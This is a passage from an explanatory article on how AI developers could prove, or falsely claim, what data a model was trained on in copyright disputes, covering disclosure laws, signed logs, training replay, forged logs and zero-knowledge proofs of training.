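| EU summary | In force | Largest 10% of scraped domains, main datasets | The AI Office, but not work by work |
| AB 2013 | In force | Datasets, in general terms | No designated auditor |
| AB 412 | Stalled in 2025 | Single registered works, on request | The owner, who would have only the developer's answer |
| French presumption | Passed by the Senate only | The work in dispute | A judge, with an expert if needed |

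In March 2026 the European Parliament suggested combining the two approaches. Its non-binding resolution, which Maurel quotes, calls for a rebuttable presumption of use where a developer has not been fully transparent.

### Records that a developer can't quietly rewrite

Bodart also warned in committee that a developer with sole control of its datasets could give the judge an incomplete or edited copy. To be believed, the developer needs records it can't change after the dispute begins.

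The cheapest method is a signed log. Before training, the developer computes a checksum of each document, combines the checksums in pairs until one remains, signs it and deposits it with a third party. Changing any document would change the final checksum. To show later that a document is in a log of a billion, the developer needs to reveal only about thirty other checksums, roughly a kilobyte. One processor running at a gigabyte per second would take about 17 hours to compute checksums for Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens.

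If the developer sorts the log by checksum, it can also show that a document is missing by revealing the two neighbouring entries the document would fall between. But this works only for an exact copy, since one extra space gives a completely different checksum. The log also doesn't show that the developer trained only on the documents listed.

To link the log to the model, the developer can save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training. A verifier loads one, repeats the recorded steps on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* and tested it on image classifiers, the largest with about 24 million parameters. Graphics chips add numbers in varying orders and round them differently, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match.

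That tolerance makes forgery possible. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues altered data slightly to make it appear to lead from one checkpoint to the next, and produced an acceptable record with less computation than honest training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer commits in advance to the random choices in training, and the verifier tests whether each checkpoint has an unusually low loss on the data it has supposedly just seen. These checks caught the known forgeries in experiments mainly on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

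Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for a tolerance by recording how the developer's chip rounded its numbers. They got identical weights on three kinds of Nvidia chip, again with GPT-2 as the largest model.

Even exact replay takes a lot of storage and computation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a checkpoint from which training can resume takes up to 840 gigabytes, so a hundred of them take up to 84 terabytes. Replaying one of the hundred segments takes 1% of the original training computation. A verifier who replays five segments at random would almost certainly catch a developer that had falsified most of its records. But if the developer hid one pirated novel in one segment, she would have a 5% chance of picking that segment.

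A zero-knowledge proof avoids the sampling. It is a mathematical certificate that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing about the inputs, which here include the training data. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built one for training in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. The certificate is 1.63 megabytes, and anyone can check it in 130 milliseconds. Producing it took 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, processing 16 images at a time. Ten thousand such steps would take 104 days, and commercial language models are thousands of times larger. The certificate also can't show where the data came from, so a developer could still list a pirated book under a false name.

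| Method | Largest model in the experiments | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Independent of the model | Hours of computing | The developer may train on data outside the log |
| Replay with tolerance | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Storage, plus 1% of training per segment in the example | Forged steps, and small additions in segments nobody replays |
| Exact replay | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | The same, plus rounding records | Small additions in segments nobody replays |
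| Zero-knowledge proof | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per training step | Disguised data |

### Why leaving something out is harder to prove

A developer can prove that it trained on a novel by pointing to one entry in its training log and replaying that step. Proving that it didn't requires accounting for every step from the random starting weights to the finished model, since the novel could have been used in any missing step.

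A complete log may not settle the matter either. Each training step changes a model's weights according to the average adjustment over a batch of texts, and different batches can have nearly the same average. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri used this to construct what they call a proof of repudiation. They took the log of a model that had trained on a particular item and replaced each batch containing the item with another that had almost the same effect. The edited log omitted the item but still led to the model, within the verifier's tolerance.

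Researchers have forged training logs for small models trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Nobody has shown that this would work for a large language model, but the possibility makes a log produced after a lawsuit starts poor evidence of innocence. Depositing the log beforehand prevents a developer from tailoring it to the claimant. Requiring the log to reproduce the model's weights exactly also helps. Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights at checkpoints that earlier work had counted as forgeable.

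The parties would also have to agree on what counts as the novel. A log may contain a translation, a paraphrase or fifty long quotations in reviews, none of which will match the book's checksum. An expert would have to search the text itself, as the publishers' experts did in the Times case. The model could also have learned the novel through distillation from another company's model.

The French bill gives the developer even more to disprove, because it presumes "use" in developing a system, not only in training the final model. Databricks objected to the DBRX claim because the authors alleged copying only during early development, but that objection would not defeat such a presumption. A developer would need records of its failed experiments as well as its finished product.

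### Complete source code and complete data

The GPL also requires disclosure, in its case of source code, but the recipient can check that the code is complete by building the program. This is how the Software Freedom Conservancy could tell that Vizio's deliveries were incomplete. To check a developer's list of training data in the same way, an author would need the data, the training code, about as much computing power as the developer used, and the model's weights to compare with her result. The developer of a closed model doesn't release the weights.

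An omission is also much easier to notice in source code. If a manufacturer leaves out a necessary file, the program won't compile, or will come out different. But a developer could leave one novel off a list of 15 trillion tokens, and a model trained from that list would work just as well.
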